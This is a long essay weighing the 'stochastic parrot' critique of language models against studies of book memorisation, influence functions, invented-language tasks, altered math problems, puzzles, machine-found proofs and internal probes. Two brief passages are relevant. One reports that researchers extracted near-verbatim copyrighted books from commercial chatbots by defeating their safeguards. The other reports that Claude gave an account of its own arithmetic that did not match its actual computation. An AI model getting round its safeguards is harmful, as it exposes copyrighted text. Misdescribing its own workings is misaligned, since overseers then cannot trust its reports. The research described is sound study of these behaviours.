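If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, the probability p of producing the whole passage is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, which is about three attempts in five. At 0.9 per token, p is about 0.005, or one attempt in 200. At 0.5 per token, which would still be good prediction for ordinary prose, p is about 10⁻¹⁵. A long passage therefore has a noticeable probability only if the model is nearly certain of almost every token. If the passage is original prose, the likely reason for that certainty is that the model has memorised it.

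Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested whether 14 models whose parameters anyone can download could reproduce passages from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used. The researchers tested passages starting every ten characters in each book. They counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of reproducing it exactly was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

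Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. Passages that the model had at least an even chance of reproducing word for word covered 43% of the Harry Potter book. Given only the first few words of chapter one, the model generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. Less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by an author who was suing Meta, could be extracted from any model. Such differences between books are not visible in an average, and the same Llama model had memorised only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3.

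Cooper and colleagues checked whether high probabilities indicate memory by running the test on books published after the Llama models finished training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came near the threshold. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. From a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it could complete only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Those quotations are common on the web, so Phi 4 had probably learned them elsewhere.

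Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, but their models have memorised books too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four products in August and September 2025. They recovered four books nearly word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two in the public domain and two still in copyright, *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. They recovered 95.8% of the Harry Potter book from Claude, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. These figures count only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words.

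Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, and usually reported the best run for each product. Even so, most runs recovered 10% of a book or less. The settings also differed between products, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. Extracting the text from Claude required deliberately defeating its safeguards, and an ordinary user would be unlikely to come across it by accident. The results still show that a product can contain most of a book that it normally declines to recite.

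When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, the extraction failed. The model wrote a scene with the right characters and much the same events as the novel, but it reproduced no stretch of the text long enough to count as extraction. The scene is new text by the measures in these studies, though a reader who knows the novel would hardly call it original.

Exact matching also misses passages that differ from the original by only a comma or a spelling. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) developed a way to add up the probabilities of many near-copies with modest computation, allowing up to five single-token changes in a 50-token passage. For OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, including near-copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract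 from 1.42% to 2.57%. The increase is greater for larger models. On *The Great Gatsby*, near-copies added 76 passages for the smallest Llama 2 model and 1,606 for the largest, which has ten times as many parameters. Earlier studies that required exact matches therefore underestimated memorisation, especially in large models.

Short passages cause the opposite error. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B was trained on with similar passages from after its training. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages it was trained on, but the same test would flag about 1.84% of passages it was not trained on, because their wording was predictable. Predictable wording therefore accounted for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length. With 50 tokens, the rates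 were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length is much better evidence of memorisation.

Cooper and colleagues also distinguish what a model has memorised from what anyone could extract from it. They compared the probabilities Llama 3.1 70B assigns to passages of *The Da Vinci Code* with those it assigns to a later book by the same author. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorised passages had probabilities around 10⁻²¹, so extracting one by repeated sampling would take far longer than the age of the universe.

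These studies refute the defence that models store only general patterns. They do not show that models only store text, since a model can memorise one book and still generalise elsewhere. The same Llama model can reproduce *1984* but almost none of *Sandman Slim*, and it would continue a page of either in fluent English.

Outsiders can find evidence that a leading commercial model has copied text, but they cannot confirm that its output is new. If a model outputs a long, distinctive passage from an existing text, that is good evidence that the passage was in its training text, even if the company publishes nothing about its data. Ahmed and colleagues used this reasoning to draw conclusions about four secret datasets. But a sentence that appears nowhere on the web may still come from a private or deleted source. Nobody outside the companies can compute n-gram novelty for these models, so studies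 that measure it use models with open data, which are usually smaller or older.

### Stored answers or worked methods

Searching for matching text can't show which training documents contributed to a model's new answer. In principle, a researcher could find out by removing one document, retraining the model and measuring how the answer's probability changes. Doing this for millions of documents is infeasible, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions.

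In training, each document pushes the model's parameters in some direction. For each answer there is also a direction of change that would make the answer more probable. If d is the document's direction and a is the answer's, the estimated influence is

influence = a · H⁻¹d

where H describes how sharply the training penalty curves in each direction. The score is high when the document pushed the parameters the way the answer needs. For a model with billions of parameters H is far too big to compute, and researchers use approximations.

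Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million training documents for their influence on the models' responses to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. A factual question might ask for the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points or solving a linear equation.

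If the models were looking up stored answers, the answers should appear in the most influential documents. For factual questions, the top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the top 500 only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that contained a step of the working but ranked lower, so gaps in the sample don't fully explain the result.

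The documents that ranked high tended to show a method. For all 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the top 100 documents included one that gave the formula for the slope of a line through two points, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), or a program for it. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, though the numbers differed. Answers to different factual questions mostly drew on different documents. So the models seem to have relied on stored answers for facts and on a general procedure for calculations.

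Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, and that the models might depend on rare documents outside it. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also did not study the effect of post-training, and they accept that a model may recite an answer to a reasoning question that appears often enough in its training text.

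Two later studies give reasons to doubt the influence scores. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, put the same questions into several answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured data. They measured the similarity between the parameter changes from different examples, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Questions on different subjects in the same kind of format scored about 0.4, while the same questions in different kinds of format scored about 0. A worked sum might therefore rank as influential on another sum because both are set out in steps.

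That worry applies only partly to the Cohere results. Kim and colleagues tested examples of the kind used in post-training, not pretraining documents, and they didn't correct for curvature. Ruis and colleagues had also tried control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, and the shared influence mostly disappeared. They acknowledge that layout explained some of the shared influence, but the influential documents for the slope questions included both JavaScript and textbook exercises, which look quite different.

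Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues' *Under the Influence* (2026) checked influence functions by retraining. They trained small models with and without the sentences that teach a particular grammatical rule or fact, then tested whether influence functions picked out those sentences. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the rule or fact. The paper lists the Cohere study among those that did not run such a check. That study's main contrast, between factual questions and arithmetic, rests on many questions and may well hold, but a claim that one particular document taught the model something would be much weaker.

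*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's first words have a large effect on how well it solves mathematics problems. After pretraining, Olmo-3-7B, a model with open data, solved 42% of the problems in the MATH-500 test. When the researchers made every response begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", it solved 78%, slightly more than a version that had gone through reinforcement learning. In the later part of the model's training text, "Okay" opens 83% of the machine-written examples of step-by-step reasoning.

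Wang and colleagues then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that text and repeated this stage of training. The edit raised the score for responses that began with "Chicken" from 2.4% to 37.2%, about the same as for responses that began with "Okay" in the same model. Without the edit, the model given the "Chicken" opening ignored one question and made up another about chicken nuggets. A similar edit made the instruction "Think duck duck goose" work about as well as "Think step by step".

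This result partly supports both sides. The link between "chicken" and careful working is an arbitrary association between words, as one would expect from a stochastic parrot. But one word can't contain the answers to 500 different problems, and the steps it triggers fit the particular problem. The model learned those steps from worked examples in its training text and can apply them to other numbers. This is a kind of recombination, but a much more useful one than stitching phrases together. The problems in MATH-500 have been public for years, so the cue could also be helping the model recall some solutions it has seen. Only tests on problems with no published answer can rule that out.

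## Experiments on unfamiliar tasks and on the models' internals

Researchers can test whether a model works from the content of a question by choosing one where familiar word patterns lead to the wrong answer. One such question is "Which is heavier, a kilogram of feathers or two kilograms of steel?" It closely resembles an old trick question whose answer is that both weigh the same. A program that relied on stored wording would tend to give that answer, even though the steel is heavier.

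A correct answer to an altered version of a familiar question is good evidence against the shallow-statistics reading, provided the altered version was not in the training text. A wrong answer is weaker evidence for that reading, because the task may have been too hard. Scattered mistakes could have many causes, but a model that keeps giving the answer to the familiar version is probably matching words.

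### Invented languages

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tests what it calls the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, that surface patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur near each other, can explain everything a model does. The researchers gave models written rules for fictional languages, with no example of a correct output, and checked whether the models followed the rules. They designed the rules so that correct output would look very unlike ordinary text.

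They tested four models in five configurations: GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a version of Llama 3 that had only been pretrained, and Qwen3 with and without a "thinking" mode in which it writes out intermediate steps. Each configuration produced 50 outputs for each of seven rules, for a total of 1,750. Most rules came in three wordings, so that a result would not depend on one phrasing.

The first set of tasks used a list of letter pairs that are very rare in English, such as "VF", "PX" and "ZD". In one condition, the model just wrote a short story. In another, the prompt described a language built from the rare pairs, but the model had to write the story in English. In the last, the prompt gave the same list and the model had to write the story in the new language. The table gives the median share of the output's letter pairs that came from the list.

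| Configuration | Ordinary story | List in prompt, story in English | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Qwen3, no thinking | 0% | 4.2% | 40% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The first three rows leave out text around the story, such as repeated instructions, while the last two cover everything the model wrote. All the models except Llama used the rare pairs heavily only when the prompt told them to, so merely having the list in the prompt can't explain the result. The list did have a small effect on its own, since a few rare pairs appeared in the English stories. This is still the easiest test to explain away, because a model could pass it by copying from a list when told to.

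In the second family of tasks, the models were told to write English stories in which every verb has a companion that is irrelevant to the sentence and ends in "-qw". A second version added that the companion should feel random and be unrelated in meaning to the real verb. "She walked strolled-qw home" might pass in the first version, but the second calls for something like "she walked boiled-qw home". Verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings, so the second version goes against a strong statistical pattern. In all five configurations, the paired verbs were less similar in meaning when the models were told to use unrelated ones, although the models also marked fewer verbs correctly.

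The third family consists of translations with an answer key. One task describes two languages, A and B. The verb ending "-qw" marks the past in A but the future in B, which marks the past with "-jx". B also expresses family relations through time, so John's grandfather is "he-before-before-John". The model has to translate two sentences, saying that Mary spoke to her mother and that her mother smiled, from A into B. "Mary's mother" must become "she-before-Mary", written "pxmqiMary", and both verb endings must change from "-qw" to "-jx". A model that copied "-qw" from the question would put both events in the future.

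The hardest task uses only digits and punctuation. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes 354075608095!-, in which 354 is "her", 0 is a space, 756 is "mother's", 8 is "cat", 95! is "was happy" and the dash ends the sentence. The digit 5 marks female gender in the first two words and the past tense in 95!.

On the translation between A and B, all five configurations came closer to the answer key than random strings did. On the digit task, where a score of 1 is a perfect match with the key, Qwen3 with thinking had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen3 with thinking sometimes matched an answer key exactly.

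To check whether their test material had appeared in training data, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for 19 phrases and ideas from their prompts and answers. Apart from very general terms, they found only one, in at most four places in any collection. The passages they looked at came from an embroidery manual and a forum question about email links. They also tested an n-gram model, which predicts text by counting word sequences, on 12 versions of the translation prompts. The model was built from the same collections, and it never ranked the first three characters of the correct continuation as most likely. A modern language model sometimes gets the same task exactly right.

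Zimmerman and colleagues present this as an existence proof. A few successes refute the claim that models can never get beyond surface patterns, but they do not show how often models will do so elsewhere. The researchers do not claim that the models have human-equivalent understanding, or even that they reason. The study examined only outputs, so it cannot identify what happens inside the models. The training data of GPT-4o and Qwen3 are also secret, and during pilot work ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of a rule weeks later.

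The study also concedes that everything the models did counts as pattern matching if a pattern can be arbitrarily abstract. The models' performance dropped steeply when letters, spaces and punctuation no longer had their usual functions. Language models are "not stochastic parrots, but they can act like them", according to one of the study's headings.

### Altered school problems

Earlier tests of this kind gave the sceptics more support. GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems that developers used for years to compare models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. The solution steps stay the same, so a model that had learned the method should do about as well on the variants as on the originals.

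Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, tested 25 models, and 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. They suspected that some of the originals had leaked into the training text. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Scores also varied between sets of variants, by more than 12% for Google's Gemma 2 9B and about 15% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Much of this spread could be chance, although the paper treats it as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. Across 50 such sets, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points. The spread from chance would be smaller, but not zero, if some questions were much harder than others.

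The most damaging result came from adding a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on problems of this kind fell by up to 65%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the strongest models then available, also did significantly worse. Most of the models examined more closely hardly improved when the prompt included eight worked solutions to the same problem without the remark.

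These mistakes fit the pattern of familiar school problems, in which a number mentioned late usually has a use, so they are evidence that the models of 2024 were partly matching patterns. Mirzadeh and colleagues went further and suggested that the models of the time were incapable of genuine logical reasoning. They compared the models unfavourably with a schoolchild who understands the mathematics, but did not test any schoolchildren, who may also assume that every number in a problem is there for a reason.

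Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main comparison on 20 of the models, using a method that accounts for some questions being harder than others. They found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants also contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple team had tried to match them. Adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. The researchers also tried four other formats for the worked examples in the prompt, including one that had the model write a short program. For five of the eight models, the effect disappeared in all four formats.

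This reanalysis weakens the claim that language models in general fail when a problem's names and numbers are changed. The drop may still have been real, because a modest drop can easily miss statistical significance with only 100 original questions. The reanalysis also left out OpenAI's models and the problems with irrelevant remarks, so the kiwi result still holds for the models of its time. The kiwi problem is a poor test of newer models, because their training data may include discussion of it.

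### Long puzzles

A second paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), tested reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. It used puzzles whose difficulty researchers can increase gradually. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell abruptly to zero beyond a certain size. The reasoning models beat ordinary ones at medium difficulty but did worse on the easiest puzzles. They wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, up to a point, and then wrote less, although they had not reached their token limit.

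*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared within days. It attributed the models' failures to the test, which had required them to write out very long lists of moves and had included some puzzles with no solution. It questioned whether such evaluations can "distinguish reasoning from typing". The comment is not entirely serious, since its acknowledgements thank Anthropic's Claude Opus for most of the writing, but marking a model down for failing an impossible puzzle is plainly a mistake.

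The length of the answers greatly affects whether a model solves the puzzle. *LEAD* (2026), a study of errors in long tasks, notes that the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle with probability p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
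|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model can therefore follow the right method throughout, with one slip in a hundred moves, and still look as if its reasoning had collapsed. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed this idea further. They found that the formula above fits real models badly, because errors within one answer are not independent. In their account, small inaccuracies build up in the mechanism by which a Transformer picks out the relevant earlier tokens, and the model outputs a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, an error rate r and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, the accuracy a on a task of length c is

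a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. The curve stays flat and then drops steeply, though the underlying process is the same at every length.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes the two Gemini models. The formula matched the results well in most cases, deviated in some and failed completely in one. The good fit shows that a sudden drop in accuracy is weak evidence for a sudden loss of reasoning. It doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism, a steady build-up of errors, is the real one, and that mechanism would not explain why reasoning models wrote less on the hardest puzzles.

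*LEAD* describes a way to tell whether a model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but carried it out wrongly. The researchers put the best strategy in the prompt and require the model to write out every move and the resulting position. In one condition, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, so it doesn't have to keep track of a long history.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that two leading models still broke down on logic-circuit problems requiring many successive steps when they had to work in text alone. Their success rate per step stayed much more stable when they could write and run code. An agent would normally run code for such a task, so the result with tools is the better guide to what deployed systems can do. The text-only result is more informative about the language model itself.

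### Problems with no published answer

An open problem in mathematics has no published solution, so a model can't recall one. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

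Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle around, which human mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

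In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, using a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. Roughly, the theorem means that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

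Both proofs passed Lean's checker. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a fluent, persuasive passage that skips the hard part fails. This removes the worry, central to Bender and Koller's octopus argument, that readers supply the meaning themselves. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but the statement is much shorter than the proof. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code for such checking, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

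A proof checker can reject wrong proofs but cannot supply right ones, and there are far too many possible texts for a program to find a long proof by luck. These results are therefore strong evidence against Bender's view that a language model gets things right only by chance. They do not settle how new the ideas in the proofs are, because the models learned their techniques from published mathematics. A sceptic can still call a proof a remix of known lemmas, but in that loose sense, the claim that models only recombine what they were trained on no longer implies any particular limit on what they can do.

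### Looking for a world model

Tests of output cannot show how a model arrives at an answer. Researchers who look inside usually begin with a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from the model's internal activity. At each token, the model's state is a long list of numbers. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers, and researchers adjust the weights until the sum predicts the fact as well as possible. If the probe works on new cases, the information is present in the state, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the state so that the probe's prediction changes, then check whether the model's output changes to match.

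The classic example uses Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small Transformer on lists of moves such as "F5, D6, C3", without telling it the rules or even that there was a board. After it had trained on 20 million synthetic games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This copy still made almost no illegal moves when tested on games with that opening, so it could not have been relying on memorized sequences.

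A probe could read the contents of each square from the model's state with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. The first successful probes were more complicated than a weighted sum, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a weighted sum is enough if the probe classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by colour. Li and colleagues also altered the state so that the probe read a flipped disc. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached that position.

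Othello is a small, self-contained game, and the model was trained on nothing else. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable stand-in for the model from units that tend to respond to recognisable things, such as a word or a topic, and traced which units influence which. They then tested the resulting explanations by changing the activity inside the original model.

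In one experiment, Claude completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it ended in "green". Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, but this model had evidently learned to prepare a word several tokens ahead, because doing so helps it choose the words in between.

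To add 36 and 59, Claude used one set of units to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they produced 95. The procedure is general, since the units for the last digit also became active in other tasks that required the same sum, such as working out the year of a journal from its volume number. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation came from text about arithmetic and did not match its own calculation.

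These findings come from selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the model's calculation. A clear case of planning shows that a model can plan, but doesn't show how often it does so.

A model can also predict accurately while having a badly flawed world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained Transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models gave legal turns almost every time and nearly always reached the destination. But they often did not treat two routes to the same corner as equivalent, which anyone with a map would do. A map reconstructed from one model's output contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass above others. When the researchers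 forced an occasional detour on a model trained on the shortest routes, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A model trained on random walks through the city did much better, presumably because its training data included what happens after a wrong turn.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for planets. A Transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted new orbits well. But when they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. It had apparently learned shortcuts that work for orbits. Like the Othello model, these are small networks trained on narrow data, so neither set of results necessarily applies to a leading language model. Together they suggest that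 training can produce anything from a usable internal map to a collection of local rules, and that good predictions alone don't show which one a model has.

Other research compares models with one another. If networks that learn from text and networks that learn from images organise things alike, the most likely reason is that both reflect the world that the texts and images describe. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used captioned pictures to compare which captions a language model placed close together with which pictures a vision model placed close together. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models. This supports Piantadosi and Hill's idea that the relations between words in text carry some of the structure of the world. But the best match was only about 0.16 on a scale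 that runs to 1, and Huh and colleagues admit that they do not know whether that is strong or weak.

### Ability alongside unreliability

If the critique means that models merely copy, or that they use only shallow statistics, it cannot explain the Othello board, the exact translations or the proofs. But a correct proof does not show that a model intends to communicate or that it bears responsibility for what it writes. When three of the October manuscripts turned out to contain a sign error, OpenAI withdrew them, and the model that had written them was not held responsible.

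Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think that the parrot metaphor suited early language models but is no longer useful. A reasoning model can write out an attempt, test it, notice an error and try again, so it gains information from its own output, which a parrot does not do. They count this as reasoning but call it brittle because the model lacks common sense and contact with the world. Others are more reluctant to call it reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not reason as humans do, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as far from settled. Much of this disagreement is about what should be called reasoning, and it does not affect whether a proof is correct.

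The same model can prove a theorem and get a simple question wrong because it has learned many procedures of uneven quality, and the wording of a prompt affects which ones it uses. Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that models often have the abstraction they need but apply a more familiar pattern instead. The kiwi mistakes fit this well. Models that could multiply and add still subtracted five because the sentence resembled ones that call for subtraction.

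How much this matters in practice depends on whether anything checks the output. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 5% of independent attempts. With 100 attempts and a proof checker, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, and the checker will identify it. Someone who asks the model once without a checker gets a wrong answer 19 times out of 20. Mathematicians can check proofs with Lean and programmers can run tests, but no comparable checker exists for questions about chest pain or a legal dispute.

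## The argument that recombination does not limit risk

Suppose the recombination claim is true, and every essay, program and proof a language model produces is a remix of its training text. According to the deployment argument, this would not show that the danger is small. The argument does not require a position on what meaning is or how a model found a proof.

### The premises

1. The harm a system causes depends on what it outputs or does, what it can reach and how often people use it.
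2. The recombination claim sets no known limit on any of these.
3. So the recombination claim cannot show that the risk is low.

For accidents, a rough formula expresses the first premise:

expected harm = number of uses × share of uses that go wrong × harm per failure

If people ask a chatbot for medical advice 10 million times a day, and one answer in 100,000 leads someone to take a dangerous dose, about 100 people a day will take one. If the developer then halves the error rate but use triples, the number rises to 150. The harm also depends on what the system can act on. If a chatbot writes a mistaken command to delete a folder, the reader may notice the mistake before running it, but an agent's software may run the command at once.

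For deliberate misuse, the middle term is instead the share of uses in which someone wants to do harm and the system succeeds in helping. A less reliable system therefore causes more accidents but is less useful to criminals, so unreliability doesn't by itself make a model more or less dangerous overall.

The second premise holds even if the claim is read most crudely, as saying that models only copy their training text. A program that did only that could still give out somebody's home address or the instructions for making a poison. Bender and colleagues (2021) described a subtler problem, in which a person asks a model for "dangerous knowledge" and, without trusting the answer, uses it as a clue to what the training text contains and then searches for the original information. Their example was advice on avoiding tax. On the loosest reading of the claim, recombination could produce any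 text, including a working computer virus.

A more precise version of the claim could set a limit. For instance, if someone showed that models cannot combine more than five steps that never occur together in their training text, then models could not carry out an attack that required combining six such steps. Nobody has established such a limit for current systems, and the limit on arithmetic that Bender and Koller proposed failed within a year.

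The argument doesn't show that the risk is high. A program that fills in weather report templates also recombines text, and it is harmless. Anyone who wants to show that a system is dangerous or safe has to examine how it behaves, what it can access and how it is used.

### Harms that need the system to work

Some harms occur only because the models are good at what they do. Gyges gives the example of students handing in a model's essays, which would gain them nothing if the model couldn't write a passable one. A graver example is a report that China's government is using models for minority languages to "deepen surveillance and control of ethnic minorities". Gyges says that whether Americans should worry about their own government doing the same depends on whether such surveillance can work, and thinks it can. Campaigners who deny this lose the trust of people who have used the models, and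 anyone who believes the campaigners may just wait for the hype to pass.

Cheating does depend on success, but surveillance can also do harm when it works badly. Suppose a program reads the messages of a million people, 100 of whom are dissidents, and flags 90% of the dissidents and 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 dissidents and 9,999 other people, so more than 99% of those it flags are not dissidents. A government that doesn't mind questioning the wrong people may use the program anyway.

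Kelsey Piper makes a related complaint about journalism in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument. She criticizes Tyler Austin Harper for writing in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models write by making statistical guesses about which word comes next. She calls such statements "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims about climate change that are rarely false but mislead readers of respected publications. For comparison, she typed "who was the president in 1880" into a copy of GPT-2 without any post-training, and it continued "and the first president ever to resign under fire". Claude had installed GPT-2 on her computer within five minutes of a casual request. It was also modifying a video game for her, and when the game crashed, it found her screenshot of the error message and fixed the fault.

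Piper goes too far when she calls Harper's description false. As a reader replied below her essay, post-training changes the model's predictions, but the model still predicts tokens. Her stronger point is that people hear "it predicts the next word" and wrongly conclude that it can't do much. The same reader had asked a Claude model to add a major feature to a project and at best saved as much time as he or she lost, because the subtler bugs took so long to find. The reader also asked where all the new software was if the models were so productive. These objections are better than a description of the mechanism because they concern what the system achieves.

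Piper doesn't claim that accepting the models' abilities settles how dangerous they are. She thinks there are reasons to believe AI will never develop a will that could conflict with humanity's, and also reasons to demand action from Congress now.

### Is a simple mechanism a sign of a small effect?

Dan Kagan-Kans makes the most general version of the argument in *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay for the news site Transformer. He quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, which all describe language models as predicting words or rearranging fragments, and objects that their writers treat a debatable description of the mechanism as proof that the technology is insignificant. He compares this to the old argument that carbon dioxide cannot warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. That argument is wrong because carbon dioxide molecules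 absorb infrared radiation in ways that nitrogen and oxygen cannot. Predicting the next token similarly sounds trivial only if one ignores what a system has to learn to do it well.

The analogy shows that a process that sounds trivial can have large effects, but not that recombining text has them. Physicists accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet because they measured how the gas absorbs radiation. For language models, the corresponding evidence comes from experiments and records of what the systems do in use.

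Kagan-Kans also argues that people who hold the autocomplete view cannot explain the trillions of dollars invested in AI without treating the whole industry as a con. But investment is weak evidence that a technology works, since investors have often been wrong. Kagan-Kans quotes Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who rejects the autocomplete view, as saying that blockchains and cryptocurrencies appear to be useless for production. Investment is better evidence about risk than about ability, because a company that has spent heavily has a reason to release its product whether or not it works well.

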